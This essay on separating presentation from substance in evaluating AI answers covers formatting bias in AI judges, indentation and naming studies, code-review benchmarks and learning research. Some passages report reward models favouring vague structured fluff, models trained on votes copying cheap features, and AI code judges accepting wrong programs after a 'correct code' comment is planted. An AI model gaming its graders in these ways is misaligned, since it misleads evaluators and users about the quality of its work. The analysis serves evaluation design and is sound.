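Two answers can contain the same information but take very different amounts of work to read. Wogalter and colleagues reproduce two versions of a warning about toxic shock syndrome, a dangerous complication that can follow the use of a diaphragm. One version gives the symptoms in a paragraph, and the other puts most of them in a bulleted list. People needed less time to search the list. The list is useful presentation here because it helps a woman with a fever find out faster whether her rash is a listed symptom.

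Liking a format is weaker evidence. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges chose the version with markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists) in 73% to 97% of pairs with identical content. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on the same 30 pairs. The paper concludes that the judges were biased and that the formatting had no real readability advantage. The evidence for bias is convincing, but it doesn't establish the second conclusion. Thirty pairs are too few to distinguish 57% from 50% or 65%, and the annotators reported which version they preferred, not how quickly they could find something in it.

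Clear presentation also helps people follow bad advice. A numbered list with the wrong dose at step 3 is easier to act on than a muddled paragraph with the same wrong dose, and therefore more dangerous. Evaluators can deal with this by giving credit for clarity only where the content is sound. A rater who gives a wrong answer two points for accuracy and five for clarity, then adds them up, is rewarding the clarity that makes the error more dangerous.

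Usefulness is a matter of fact, and a designer who is unsure can settle it by experiment.

### What survives an explanation

Some presentation influences people only as long as they don't notice it. Most raters would want to reconsider if they learned that they had chosen an answer because it sounded more certain, although its evidence was no better. They would have no reason to reconsider if they had chosen it because bold type helped them see the allergy warning. In the prescription-label interviews, patients said that yellow highlighting drew their attention to the instruction, and they approved of it for that reason.

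Presentation can change what people do without helping them. Putting "ACT NOW" in capitals above routine advice about renewing a passport may well get more people to renew, but a reader who later learns that there was no hurry would feel used. The designer shouldn't count such pressure as useful presentation.

The question is fair to jokes, even though explaining a joke usually ruins it, because the listener only has to be content, on reflection, to have been amused, and most are. Flattery is harder, because some people know they are being flattered and enjoy it. Here it helps to ask about the person's judgment instead of their pleasure. Someone can enjoy being told that their business plan is brilliant and still not want the compliment to determine whose tax advice they follow. If they asked for a pep talk, then encouragement was part of the request.

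People are not very good at predicting their own reactions, so a designer should show raters both versions and explain the influence before asking them about it. Even then, some will defend a choice simply because they made it.

### What a bad answer can copy

A feature is evidence of quality only if good answers have it more often than bad ones. In odds:

```
odds that an answer is good,      odds that an answer      share of good answers with the feature
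given that it has the feature  =  is good beforehand    ×  --------------------------------------

share of bad answers with the feature
```

Suppose half of all answers are good, and headings appear in 80% of the good answers but only 20% of the bad ones. An answer with headings then has an 80% chance of being good. If developers train their models to win votes, headings will soon appear in 80% of the bad answers too. The chance that an answer with headings is good will then fall to 50%, and headings will no longer help raters tell good answers from bad ones.

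Headings are easy to add to an answer with little content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's on features such as structure, jargon and vagueness. In one example, most people preferred an answer with specific technical details, but the reward models chose one that listed "approaches", "applications" and "challenges", each with a phrase that could fit almost any subject.

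A worked check is much harder to fake. An answer that gives 17 × 23 as 391 can show that 391 ÷ 17 = 23. The same check fails for an answer of 381, because 381 ÷ 17 is about 22.4. A wrong answer could include a false check, but that gives the rater another chance to catch the mistake.

How easily a model can produce a feature depends on how narrowly the designer defines it. A model can use bold type in any answer, but to bold the step people get wrong, it has to identify that step. Similarly, adding a link is easy, but linking to a page that supports the claim requires finding one.

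Some features are easy to produce and still useful, such as line breaks between the steps of a repair. An evaluator who wants to find out which model knows more about repairs can add line breaks to both answers and lose very little. A developer training a model should keep rewarding line breaks, because the model may otherwise stop using them, but should treat them as a minimum standard and give no extra reward for more. A feature that is difficult to produce may also be worthless. Writing mortgage advice so that the first letters of the lines spell MORTGAGE takes skill but doesn't help the borrower.

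### From answers to classes

| What the designer finds | Class | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The request asked for it | Constitutive | Leave it alone and score whether the answer delivers it |
| Nobody asked for it, but it helps the recipient, who would still value it on reflection | Useful | Let it count, or give it to both answers if any answer could have it |
| It wins votes without such help | Approval-only | Remove it or subtract its influence |

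An elegant sentence in an answer about tax falls between the last two rows. It doesn't help the reader file a return, but they may enjoy it and see nothing wrong with that. In a comparison of tax advice, it should count as approval-only presentation or, at most, as a tiebreaker.

Bold type causes the most common conflict, because it can guide the reader to a deadline and also make the whole answer look more competent than it is. As a first step, an annotator can mark the bold phrases that a reader needs in order to act, and the evaluator can keep those bold and remove the bolding from the rest.

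When the annotators can't agree on which phrases those are, the designer has to decide which mistake would be worse. In instructions for injecting insulin, overlooking a dose limit is far worse than being a little too impressed by the layout, so the bold type should stay. In a public ranking of general chat, the incentive to decorate answers is a good reason to subtract the influence of decoration.

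A reward model needs a single score, so raters can judge substance first and presentation second. They first compare neutral rewrites of the answers for errors that would change what the recipient believes or does. They compare the originals only if the answers are about equally sound. Bold type can then decide between two good answers but can't make up for a wrong dose. The first comparison is limited to serious errors because otherwise a misspelt street name would outweigh a much clearer explanation. The procedure also has to exempt constitutive presentation, such as the verse form of a limerick, which a neutral rewrite would remove.

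### A bulleted list in three tasks

Suppose one person asks for an onion soup recipe, another for an argument that a tenant may withhold rent after a month without heating, and a third for a eulogy to read at a grandmother's funeral. For each request, one model answers in bullets and another in continuous prose.

| | Recipe | Legal argument | Eulogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for? | Customary for ingredients, but not essential | No | No, the genre is a speech |
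| Helps? | Yes, with shopping and checking | With a list of conditions, but not with the reasoning | Perhaps the speaker, but not the mourners |
| Valued on reflection? | Yes | Not if it hid a gap | Only as notes |
| Cheap to copy? | Bullets are, a complete list isn't | Yes | Yes |
| Class | Useful | Useful for conditions, otherwise approval-only | A missing constitutive form |

Many older cookbooks mention ingredients only in the running text, so a separate list isn't essential to a recipe. But a list is very useful when shopping, and it makes omissions easier to spot, such as when step 5 calls for sherry that isn't listed. An evaluator could have the ingredients of both recipes put into lists, as long as the rewriter doesn't add the missing sherry. The steps should have numbers instead of bullets because their order matters.

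Bullets are riskier for the legal argument. An answer might list four points: the lease promises heating, the heating failed, the tenant told the landlord, and the tenant may withhold rent. The list doesn't show whether telling the landlord is a condition for withholding rent or just something that happened. Continuous prose would normally make this clear with an "if" or a "because". Bullets let a writer omit the connection, so a weak argument can look tidy. But if the law sets three conditions that must all hold, listing them helps a reader check each one.

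Turning a legal argument from good prose into bullets deletes the reasoning between its claims. A rewriter who turns bullets into prose has to supply that reasoning, and may quietly repair an argument that didn't work. Evaluators should therefore leave the format of legal arguments alone and ask raters whether each step follows from the ones before it.

The eulogy in bullets isn't a eulogy, whatever memories it contains, because a grandchild can't stand up and read "Loved gardening" followed by "Strict about thank-you letters". Rewriting both answers as prose would supply the speech that the weaker model didn't write. If the grandchild had wanted notes to speak from, the verdict would reverse, because bullets would be the requested form and three polished paragraphs would be harder to use.

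### Neutral prose is a style too

Critics of normalization can fairly object that plain prose is itself a style, and that it suits some readers better than others. A blind reader whose software jumps from heading to heading can't navigate that way when a rewriter removes the headings. Larkin and Simon give the more extreme example of Serbian and Croatian, which are nearly the same spoken language. They say that Serbs and Croats could read each other's newspapers only with the greatest difficulty, because one used the Cyrillic alphabet and the other the Roman. They probably overstate the difficulty, since Yugoslav schools taught both alphabets, but familiarity with a form does affect how easily people can use it.

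Some features also have no neutral setting. An answer can leave out emojis, but it must have some length, order and degree of confidence. A French answer that addresses the reader must use either the familiar *tu* or the formal *vous*, so a rewriter that always picks *vous* makes these answers formal, not neutral. Sander treats this choice as colouring that conveys something about the relationship even when the speaker isn't trying to communicate it.

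This objection refutes the claim that neutral rewriting shows raters pure substance, but the practice still helps because two answers in the same style are easier to compare on content, even if that style suits some readers better than others. However, rewriting barely changes the answers of a system that already writes in the target style, while a competitor's answers risk losing something in every sentence. Evaluators should therefore choose a target style that suits the intended readers, say what it is, and repeat part of the comparison in a different style. If the winner changes, style is still affecting the result.

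### When recipients differ

The same diagram can help one student and be useless to another. Larkin and Simon suggest that some physics students won't draw diagrams because they haven't learned to make inferences from them. Waszek (2023) argues in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* that Larkin and Simon's approach can compare representations only together with a particular way of using them. If that is right, the claim that lists are useful is incomplete unless we specify for whom and for what.

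Votes seem to show enormous differences between people. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked AI models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences.

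Much of that divergence may be noise. Users had an average of 59 distinct queries each, and some had as few as 25. With 20 models, 59 comparisons give each model about six appearances, so one or two votes can rearrange a user's ranking. The same votes also produce both 0.43 and 0.04, which suggests that much of the result comes from the method. A better test would rank the models twice for each user, from separate halves of their votes, and check whether those two rankings agree with each other more than with other users' rankings.

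One list of good and bad features can't serve every recipient, but a designer can write rules for particular audiences. A rule can say that recipes for home cooks get ingredient lists, and that explanations for physics students keep their diagrams if the students know how to read them. When a feature helps only part of a mixed audience, the safest course is to keep it, recruit raters from each group, and report their results separately. The raters also have to represent the right people. When a doctor asks for a leaflet about migraine, the doctor can judge whether it is accurate, but only patients can show whether they understand it.

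## Code: layout, names and comments

In code, software can partly separate presentation from substance. Automatic formatters rewrite a program's spacing and line breaks in a standard style, and a good one can check that it has changed nothing else.

Black, a formatter for Python code, does this by comparing syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program fit together. The tree for `2+3*n` has an addition at the top, with 2 on one side and the multiplication of 3 and n on the other. Black parses the original program into a tree, changes the layout, parses the result and checks that the two trees are effectively equivalent. `2 + 3 * n` passes because only the spacing is different, but `(2+3)*n` would fail.

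The code formatter Black almost entirely ignores the previous layout, so two answers in different styles come out in the same style. Evaluators should leave off its "fast" option, which skips the check that the reformatted code is equivalent to the original. The exceptions to strict equivalence are minor. An older copy of Black's style guide lists three, including tidying the whitespace in docstrings, the descriptions programmers write at the top of a function.

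The check misses changes to comments, the notes programmers leave for each other. Python syntax trees don't include them, so a tool that deleted every comment would pass. Matching trees show that the computer will do the same thing with both versions, but a person may still find one much harder to work with.

### Python needs indentation and Java doesn't

This Python fragment adds up an order:

```python
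for item in basket:
    total += item.price
total += delivery
```

The second line belongs to the loop because it is indented, so the program adds the price of every item and then adds delivery once. If someone indents the last line as well, a customer who buys three items pays for delivery three times. A formatter can change the depth of the indentation, but the same lines must stay inside the loop. A neutral rewriter that drops leading spaces breaks the program. Code blocks keep those spaces, which may be one reason they tended to win votes for programming answers on the French site.

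Java marks the same structure with curly brackets and ignores the spaces. Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues (2019) point out in *Indentation* that indentation is optional in Java. It therefore has value only if it helps people read, and experiments on whether it does have produced conflicting results.

### Three indentation experiments

In *Indentation in Source Code* (2023), Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues gave ten students and ten professional developers short Java programs that contained only conditions and print commands. They asked what each program would print and measured how long people took to answer correctly. On average, people took 179% longer without indentation, or nearly three times as long.

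A small example in the same style suggests why:

```
if (a != b) {            if (a != b) {
    if (b > 10) {        if (b > 10) {
        print(1);        print(1);
    } else {             } else {
        print(2);        print(2);
    }                    }
} else {                 } else {
    print(3);            print(3);
}                        }
```

Suppose a and b are both 5. The first condition is false, so the reader needs the `else` that goes with it. On the left, that `else` lines up with the first `if`, and the reader can jump straight to it. On the right, the two `else` lines look the same, so the reader has to match brackets to find which one applies.

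A later experiment tested this explanation on 27 people, using generated programs instead of hand-picked ones. Unindented code took 2.13 times as long to read, and the gap grew with the amount of code that indentation let people skip. The link with skipping held for the group as a whole, but the researchers couldn't show it for every participant.

Bauer and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect. They analyzed results from 22 people, mostly students, who worked out what four 17-line Java programs would print:

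| Indentation | Median time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 seconds | 73% |
| 2 spaces | 98 seconds | 68% |
| 4 spaces | 93 seconds | 77% |
| 8 spaces | 85 seconds | 55% |

The tasks explain much of the disagreement. One of these four programs goes through five numbers, adds up the odd and even ones separately, and subtracts one total from the other. Someone who sees the structure at a glance still has to do the sums, and there is very little code to skip. In *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, Feitelson (2021) uses this study as an example of a poor match between task and question, because a test of indentation needs a task that depends on the structure of the code. The 1983 study that Bauer and colleagues tried to replicate did find a benefit. It used a program of about 100 lines, and some of its questions required people to navigate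 the code.

At each level of indentation in the 2019 experiment, the middle half of the times covered a range of 35 to 59 seconds, so a saving of five seconds would have been hard to detect. Bauer and colleagues estimated that they would have needed 304 participants to detect a small effect reliably.

The 179% figure comes from programs in which finding the right branch is nearly the whole task. Reading ordinary code also takes thought, so the benefit there is probably much smaller. Morzeck and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment that was closer to real code review. In it, 88 first-year students looked for bugs in about 100 lines of Java. The students found 25% fewer bugs when the indentation was faulty. This was a small effect by the usual statistical measure, and the original report gives few details about the code.

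### Why ratings of readability are weak evidence

In a 1974 experiment that Morzeck and colleagues also review, 24 participants read a program for five minutes and then rated their own understanding. They gave higher ratings when the layout showed the program's structure. They then studied the program in detail and changed it, but the report mentions no benefit from the layout in those changes or in their later ratings. A vote in a pairwise comparison is much like the first rating, because the rater usually doesn't have to change the code.

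Ratings can still agree with performance. In the 2023 experiment, people found unindented code more demanding and frustrating, and they were also slower with it. But a rating alone can't show whether a layout saves time or only looks familiar. Researchers often rely on opinion anyway. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies, of which 30 collected opinions, and nine of those measured nothing else.

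Evaluators can format both Java answers without knowing exactly how much indentation helps, because raters get whatever benefit there is and the programs still do the same thing. Removing the indentation from both would also treat the two models equally, but raters would probably work more slowly and might miss more bugs.

### What a formatter leaves alone

Oliveira and colleagues use "legibility" for the effects of visual features such as spacing, and "readability" for the effects of features such as names and the choice of programming constructs. A formatter improves only legibility. The other features need separate decisions:

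| Feature | Does a formatter change it? | Is it in the syntax tree? | What a neutral rewriter could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing and line breaks | Yes | Only where they carry structure, as in Python | The program itself, in Python |
| Names | No | Yes | The purpose and units of values |
| Comments | Only their spacing | No | Reasons and warnings |
| Function boundaries | No | Yes | Parts that others can reuse or test separately |
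| Size of a change | Yes, if it reformats a whole file | No | A reviewer's view of what is new |

### Names can inform or mislead

Names make up about a third of the tokens and two thirds of the characters in large open-source projects, according to *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024). A rewriter that replaces them therefore changes most of what a programmer reads. It also has no neutral names to use instead, since two developers rarely choose the same name for the same thing.

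Descriptive names don't always help. Feitelson recounts an experiment in which people saw six real functions with either their original names or a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, the original names didn't make people significantly faster. Several people also made mistakes, all with the original names. Feitelson also gives the example of an array of numbers called `str`, short for "start", which programmers would normally expect to be a string of text.

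Longer names aren't automatically better either. Alpern and colleagues taught one group of programmers to choose the concepts a name should express, then the words for those concepts, and then how to combine the words. Independent judges preferred the resulting names. The researchers told another group only that longer names were better, and that group didn't improve. Rewarding length would therefore encourage longer names, which any model can produce, without making the code clearer.

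Replacing all names with meaningless ones to make a comparison fairer can make the judge worse. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked AI judges to assess correct and incorrect solutions to beginners' programming problems. GPT-4o rejected 63.1% of the incorrect Python programs in their original form, but only 55.4% after the researchers replaced the variable names with random letters. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) also found that names affect how well AI models understand code, but it used deliberately confusing names, so it can't show how often this causes failures in real projects.

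### Comments need checking

A good comment gives a reason that the code can't express, such as why a program waits two seconds before it retries a connection. Some experimental evidence suggests that comments help people. Morzeck and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment in which people had to supply a missing line in a Fortran program. Those whose program had both indentation and comments throughout gave more correct answers, but it is hard to credit the comments alone because the two were combined.

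Comments can also lead judges to accept more incorrect code. When Moon and colleagues put the comment "correct code" at the top of each Python program, GPT-4o rejected 51.0% of the incorrect programs, down from 63.1%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure fell from 80.7% to 65.3%. Telling judges to write test cases before scoring didn't remove the problem. These models are old, but the much newer AI reviewers also preferred confidently worded papers, which suggests that the weakness may persist.

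Moon and colleagues also added comments that misdescribed what the program did. GPT-4o accepted only 60.5% of the correct Python programs with these comments, down from 84.7%. They treat this as a bias because the program still works, which is right if the judge only has to decide whether it works. But the next programmer may believe the comment and introduce a bug, so a judge of the whole answer should count a false comment as a fault.

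The value of such features also varies with the code. *Investigating the Readability of Test Code Combining Scientific and Practical Views* (Winkler, Urbanke and Ramler, 2024) reports an experiment on test code, which developers write to test other code. Features that practitioners recommend significantly affected readability in only half of the selected test cases.

### What maintainers reject

Someone who wants a script to rename holiday photos may never open it again. In a long-lived project, other people have to read and change the code for years, and the maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the shared program.

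AI-written code that passes automatic tests is often still not good enough for maintainers to accept. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the tests.

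That figure is adjusted for noise in the reviews. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already merged, so some rejections reflect one reviewer's taste. Many other rejections had nothing to do with style, because the change didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Poor code quality, such as wordy code or disregard for a project's conventions, was a separate reason. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about today's models, but passing tests is still different from being fit to merge.

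FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, comes close to judging substance first and presentation second. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers write the criteria for tasks from their own projects. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before the maintainers would merge it. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, however readable it is. Changes that pass all the blockers earn points for the criteria they meet, including style and readability. However, maintainers can also make a structural requirement a blocker.

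In one FrontierCode task, the model had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a multi-line warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, yet the change fails a blocker. If someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to save warnings in a file, the file would contain only the first line of that warning.

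Function boundaries matter for the same reason. When several parts of a program share a function, a programmer can correct a mistake once instead of in every copy. A neutral rewriter that combines functions to make an answer look simpler can remove this advantage even if the program's output stays the same.

The size of a change affects how much a reviewer has to check. FrontierCode can limit the files and the number of lines a model changes, and can require a change to stay within one function. An evaluator who formats the code afterwards can turn a two-line fix into hundreds of changed lines, which hides the size of the model's own change. The evaluator can avoid this by formatting the original file first and then comparing each model's formatted version with it.

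Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness. When a user reports a bug, the model should also fix the same bug in closely related parts of the program. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The drop doesn't measure the importance of style, because the new version also has larger tasks and stricter correctness requirements.

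The evidence for function boundaries and small changes is therefore expert judgment about particular projects, which is weaker than a timed experiment. FrontierCode also uses an AI judge for some code-quality criteria, and persuasive comments might influence that judge. As a safeguard, task authors try to get a passing score with deliberately wrong or incomplete solutions, then tighten the criteria.

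### One function, three treatments

Suppose someone asks for a Python function that divides a bill among several people in whole cents, with shares that add up to the total. Model A answers:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents,people):
  # The first few people pay one cent more, so no cents go missing.
  share,left_over=divmod(total_cents,people)
  return [share+1]*left_over+[share]*(people-left_over)
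```

Model B answers:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    # Verified: the shares always add up exactly to the total.
    fair_share = round(total_cents / people)
    return [fair_share] * people
```

A's code is cramped but correct. For 1,000 cents and three people, its `divmod` gives a share of 333 with 1 cent left over, so the function returns 334, 333 and 333. B's code looks careful, but it wrongly returns 333 three times and loses a cent.

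Formatting both answers alike changes only A:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    # The first few people pay one cent more, so no cents go missing.
    share, left_over = divmod(total_cents, people)
    return [share + 1] * left_over + [share] * (people - left_over)
```

B no longer has the advantage of a tidier layout, and A's code still does exactly what it did before.

Stripping the comments removes a false assurance from B, which makes the comparison fairer. But it also removes A's explanation for the unequal shares, and without it a later programmer might think they are a mistake and "correct" them.

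Renaming everything turns A into this:

```python
def f(a, b):
    c, d = divmod(a, b)
    return [c + 1] * d + [c] * (b - d)
```

The arithmetic is the same, but the user can no longer see that the function expects cents. Someone who enters 10 for a ten-euro bill gets shares of 4, 3 and 3, and may well charge people those amounts in euros. Python calls that name their inputs, such as `split_bill(total_cents=1000, people=3)`, also fail after the renaming. B loses the flattering name `fair_share`, but this small gain doesn't justify the damage to A.

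### A rule for code

Evaluators should test the code as the model delivered it, then run the same formatter on both answers before raters see them. They shouldn't repair Python indentation that stops the program from running or changes its result, because that is an error in the answer. If the user asked for code that passes a project's style checks, evaluators should run those checks and record the results before formatting.

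Names should stay as they are. Raters can credit a name that makes a value's purpose or unit clear, and mark down one that contradicts the code. Function boundaries and the size of the change should also stay, and should count when others will maintain the code. For a script that someone will run once, they matter little unless the user asked for them.

Comments need two rounds of judging. In the first, raters or AI judges read a copy of the code without comments and decide whether it works, running tests where possible. In the second, they see the comments and credit only those that are true and useful to the reader, such as A's explanation of the extra cent. "Verified" and "production-ready" get no credit in either answer, because a model can write them above any code. A false assurance, as in B, counts as a further fault, since the user may rely on it and skip the test that would have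 found the missing cent.

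## Teaching: structure that helps learners and structure that only pleases them

Explanations are harder to test than programs. An evaluator can run two programs and see whether they give the same result, but the result of an explanation is what a student can do afterwards, perhaps a week later and on a different problem. A rater who compares two explanations sees only the text, and often knows the subject already.

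Besides stating facts, a teaching answer puts the steps in an order the student can follow and marks the most important one. It may include a worked example or a question, or leave out the solution until the student has tried the problem. Rewriting the answer in a neutral style can remove most of this, even if the facts stay the same.

### One algebra answer, rewritten

A student writes, "I solved 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 and got x = −1, but the book says that's wrong. What did I do?" One model answers:

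> Your method is fine, but one sign is wrong. **The −2 multiplies both terms in the bracket, including the −3.** Here is the same step in another equation:
>
> ```
> 7 − 3(y − 2) = 4
> 7 − 3y + 6 = 4      because −3 × −2 = +6
> 13 − 3y = 4
> y = 3
> ```
>
> In your equation, what is −2 × −3? You could try writing out your new second line and solving it before you read on.
>
> You should have 5 − 2x + 6 = 1, which gives x = 5.

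A neutral rewrite might read:

> The solution is x = 5. The second line should be 5 − 2x + 6 = 1, because −2 × −3 = 6. The method was fine, but one sign was wrong. The −2 multiplies both terms in the bracket, including the −3. In the equation 7 − 3(y − 2) = 4, the same step gives 7 − 3y + 6 = 4, because −3 × −2 = 6. This leads to 13 − 3y = 4 and y = 3.

The rewrite keeps every statement, but the student now reads the solution first and has nothing left to work out. The worked equation comes too late to help with the attempt. The rewrite also drops the question, and a check that compares claims won't detect this because a question isn't a claim.

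The rewrite would be better for some people, such as an engineer who needs x in the middle of a calculation and wants to see 5 in the first line. The evaluator therefore has to know whether the person is trying to learn. "What did I do?" makes that clear, and so do a developer's instructions on a tutoring site. If the person writes only "Solve this", it's unclear whether they want to learn, and raters shouldn't mark an answer down for guessing either way.

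### What cues and worked examples add

The broadest evidence on layout concerns *cues*, such as headings, bold type, colour and arrows, that direct learners to the relevant information. Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey pooled 103 studies with 12,201 participants in a 2018 meta-analysis. *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), a research summary for teachers from Clearing House Unterricht at a German university, reports the results. Most of the studies were tightly controlled laboratory experiments. They tested whether learners could reproduce the material (retention) or apply it to other tasks (transfer).

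The effect size g is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. Cues raised retention by 0.53 and transfer by 0.33. Put another way, about 70% of the learners with cues remembered more than the average learner without them, and just over 60% did better on transfer. Some of the detailed results, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant:

| | Comparisons (retention / transfer) | Retention | Transfer |
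|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, bold type and similar cues in text | 57 / 9 | 0.71* | 0.35* |
| Learners with little prior knowledge | 37 / 22 | 0.42* | 0.39* |
| Learners with more prior knowledge | 20 / 16 | 0.67* | 0.55* |
| Physics | 36 / 23 | 0.43* | 0.44* |
| Mathematics | 9 / 9 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Flashing parts of a picture | 3 / 3 | −0.56 | −0.47 |

Headings and bold type clearly help people remember a text. The evidence that they help people use what they have read is thinner, with only nine comparisons. Most of the retention results come from university students. There was no detectable benefit in mathematics, which Schneider and colleagues attribute to the subject's abstract content and the small amount of text.

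Learners also spent longer on material with cues (g = 0.30), so extra study time may be one of the ways that cues help.

In an experiment described in the same summary, Reisslein, Johnson and Reisslein taught 74 students aged 14 and 15 about electric circuits. One group saw everything in black and white, while the other saw voltage in blue, current in red and resistance in black. Everyone took the final test on paper in black and white, and the group that had learned with colours still did better. The colours had therefore helped the students learn, not just find their way around the page.

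In all this research, the designer put the cues where they were relevant, so the results support bolding the sentence about the −2 in the algebra answer, but not using bold throughout the answer.

Worked examples have good evidence in mathematics, the subject where cues have the least. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48. Examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it. Correct examples alone worked better than incorrect ones or a mixture.

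The benefit of worked examples was smaller when the material also prompted students to explain the example to themselves. So adding a tutor's question doesn't necessarily improve an answer, even though it looks like good teaching to a rater. In the algebra answer, the evidence for the worked equation is stronger than the evidence for the question after it.

### Lessons that feel better than they teach

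A smooth delivery can mislead learners about which explanation works, even though asking them would be the easiest way to find out. In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues recorded two versions of a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, which deals with how people tell a signal from noise. The script, slides and animations were the same, and the students never saw the lecturer. In one version she spoke smoothly and confidently, and in the other she stumbled, paused awkwardly and said "um" a lot.

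In the first experiment, students rated the fluent lecturer 1.26 standard deviations higher for effectiveness than the halting one. Fluency didn't change how much they thought they had learned, since both groups predicted an average score of 62% on a test straight after the lecture. They scored 66% after the fluent lecture and 65% after the halting one.

In an earlier experiment with a one-minute video, fluency had affected both students' ratings of the lecturer and their predictions of how much they would recall. They gave the fluent lecturer 4.2 out of 5 and the halting one 1.5, and those who saw the fluent version expected to recall about twice as much as they actually did. The longer lecture may have given students more evidence for judging their own learning.

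The 22-minute experiment had about 35 students per version, too few to rule out an effect of fluency on learning. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with effects from an 8-point loss to a 10-point gain. Carpenter and colleagues repeated the experiment with delays of ten minutes and one day, and scores still didn't differ consistently. Other research has found lower quiz scores after a halting delivery. Fluency may therefore help learning a little, but it affects ratings much more.

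Learners can also prefer the lesson that teaches them less. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues randomly divided 149 Harvard physics students between two rooms for two classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. Each student had one passive class and one active class, and the two instructors swapped methods between topics.

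In the passive class, the instructor solved sample problems while the students listened and filled in the answers on a handout. In the active class, the students first tried each problem in small groups, and then the instructor gave them the same solution. The slides and handouts were identical. Another researcher wrote the tests from a list of learning objectives, without seeing the course materials.

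Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but reported learning 0.56 standard deviations less. In interviews, 15 of 17 students said the active class was disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 described frustration and confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that students took the effort of learning as a sign that they weren't learning.

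Much like the two algebra answers, the two classes gave the same information, but one made students try before seeing the solution. A student asked to vote on the algebra answers might well choose the rewrite because it is easier to read, and a reward model trained on such votes would learn to score answers higher for giving the solution away. But group work and a passing instructor, which a written answer lacks, may have added to the benefit in the classroom. The test also came at the end of each class, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasted.

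Students don't always undervalue active teaching. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a similar crossover trial in which students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. It suggests that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. In the Harvard study, students who already knew more physics also judged their learning more accurately. If this pattern holds generally, learners' ratings are least reliable among beginners.

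Explaining the problem to students changes their opinions. When the interviewers showed the 17 students the results, 14 said they would study differently. In a later course, the instructor spent 20 minutes at the start explaining why a smooth lecture can mislead, and by the end of the semester more than 65% of students reported a better opinion of active learning. There was no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway.

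One test of a preference is whether it survives an explanation, and the preference for the smoother lesson does badly on that test. Raters given a similar briefing might be more cautious about polish, but they still wouldn't know which explanation teaches more.

Using a model more doesn't solve this either. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold type mattered less to French voters after several exchanges, but they were still voting on answers rather than solving new problems.

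### Beginners and experienced readers need different explanations

A beginner learning about a faulty heart valve needs an explanation that connects cause and effect: "Because the valve leaks, some blood flows backwards, so the heart has to pump it again and works harder." A medical student who reads only "The valve leaks. The heart works harder" can supply the missing connection, and may understand the subject better for having done so.

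In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), Danielle McNamara and colleagues found that readers with little background knowledge did better with a well-connected text, but readers who knew more could gain a deeper understanding from a less connected one. Editing Research's *How less clarity could improve active processing* (2022) explains that too much help with the connections may deprive learners of the understanding that comes from making them themselves.

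People can remember a text without understanding what it describes. Someone may be able to repeat that the heart works harder but not say what would happen if a surgeon repaired the valve. A test of the wording alone could miss the benefit of having worked out how the valve affects the heart's workload.

Educational psychologists have found similar reversals with other teaching methods. In this *expertise reversal effect*, help designed for beginners can become useless or even harmful as learners advance. But the pattern isn't consistent. A meta-analysis by Richter, Scheiter and Eitel covered 27 studies of cues that link text to pictures. *Code for meta-analysis* reports that it found a correlation of 0.17 between cues and performance (a g of about 0.35), and that the benefit was mainly for learners with little prior knowledge. Schneider and colleagues covered more kinds of cue and found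 no such pattern. Their estimates were higher for more knowledgeable learners, but not significantly so.

Later research suggests that young readers of a difficult text need explanations of the ideas as well as linking words. For example, adding "because" to a sentence about a valve doesn't help a child who doesn't know what a valve does.

None of this justifies giving an answer credit for gaps. A missing connection may challenge an expert in a useful way, but it may also mean the writer didn't know it. Evaluators should still stop a rewriter from adding or removing words such as "because" and "so", since that changes how much work is left to the reader. They should also keep results for beginners and advanced learners separate, because a feature that helps one group as much as it harms the other would seem to have no effect in the combined results.

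Choosing raters raises the same difficulty. A mathematician judging the algebra answers will catch any errors, but already knows why −2 × −3 is 6 and may find the worked equation tedious.

### How researchers grade AI tutors

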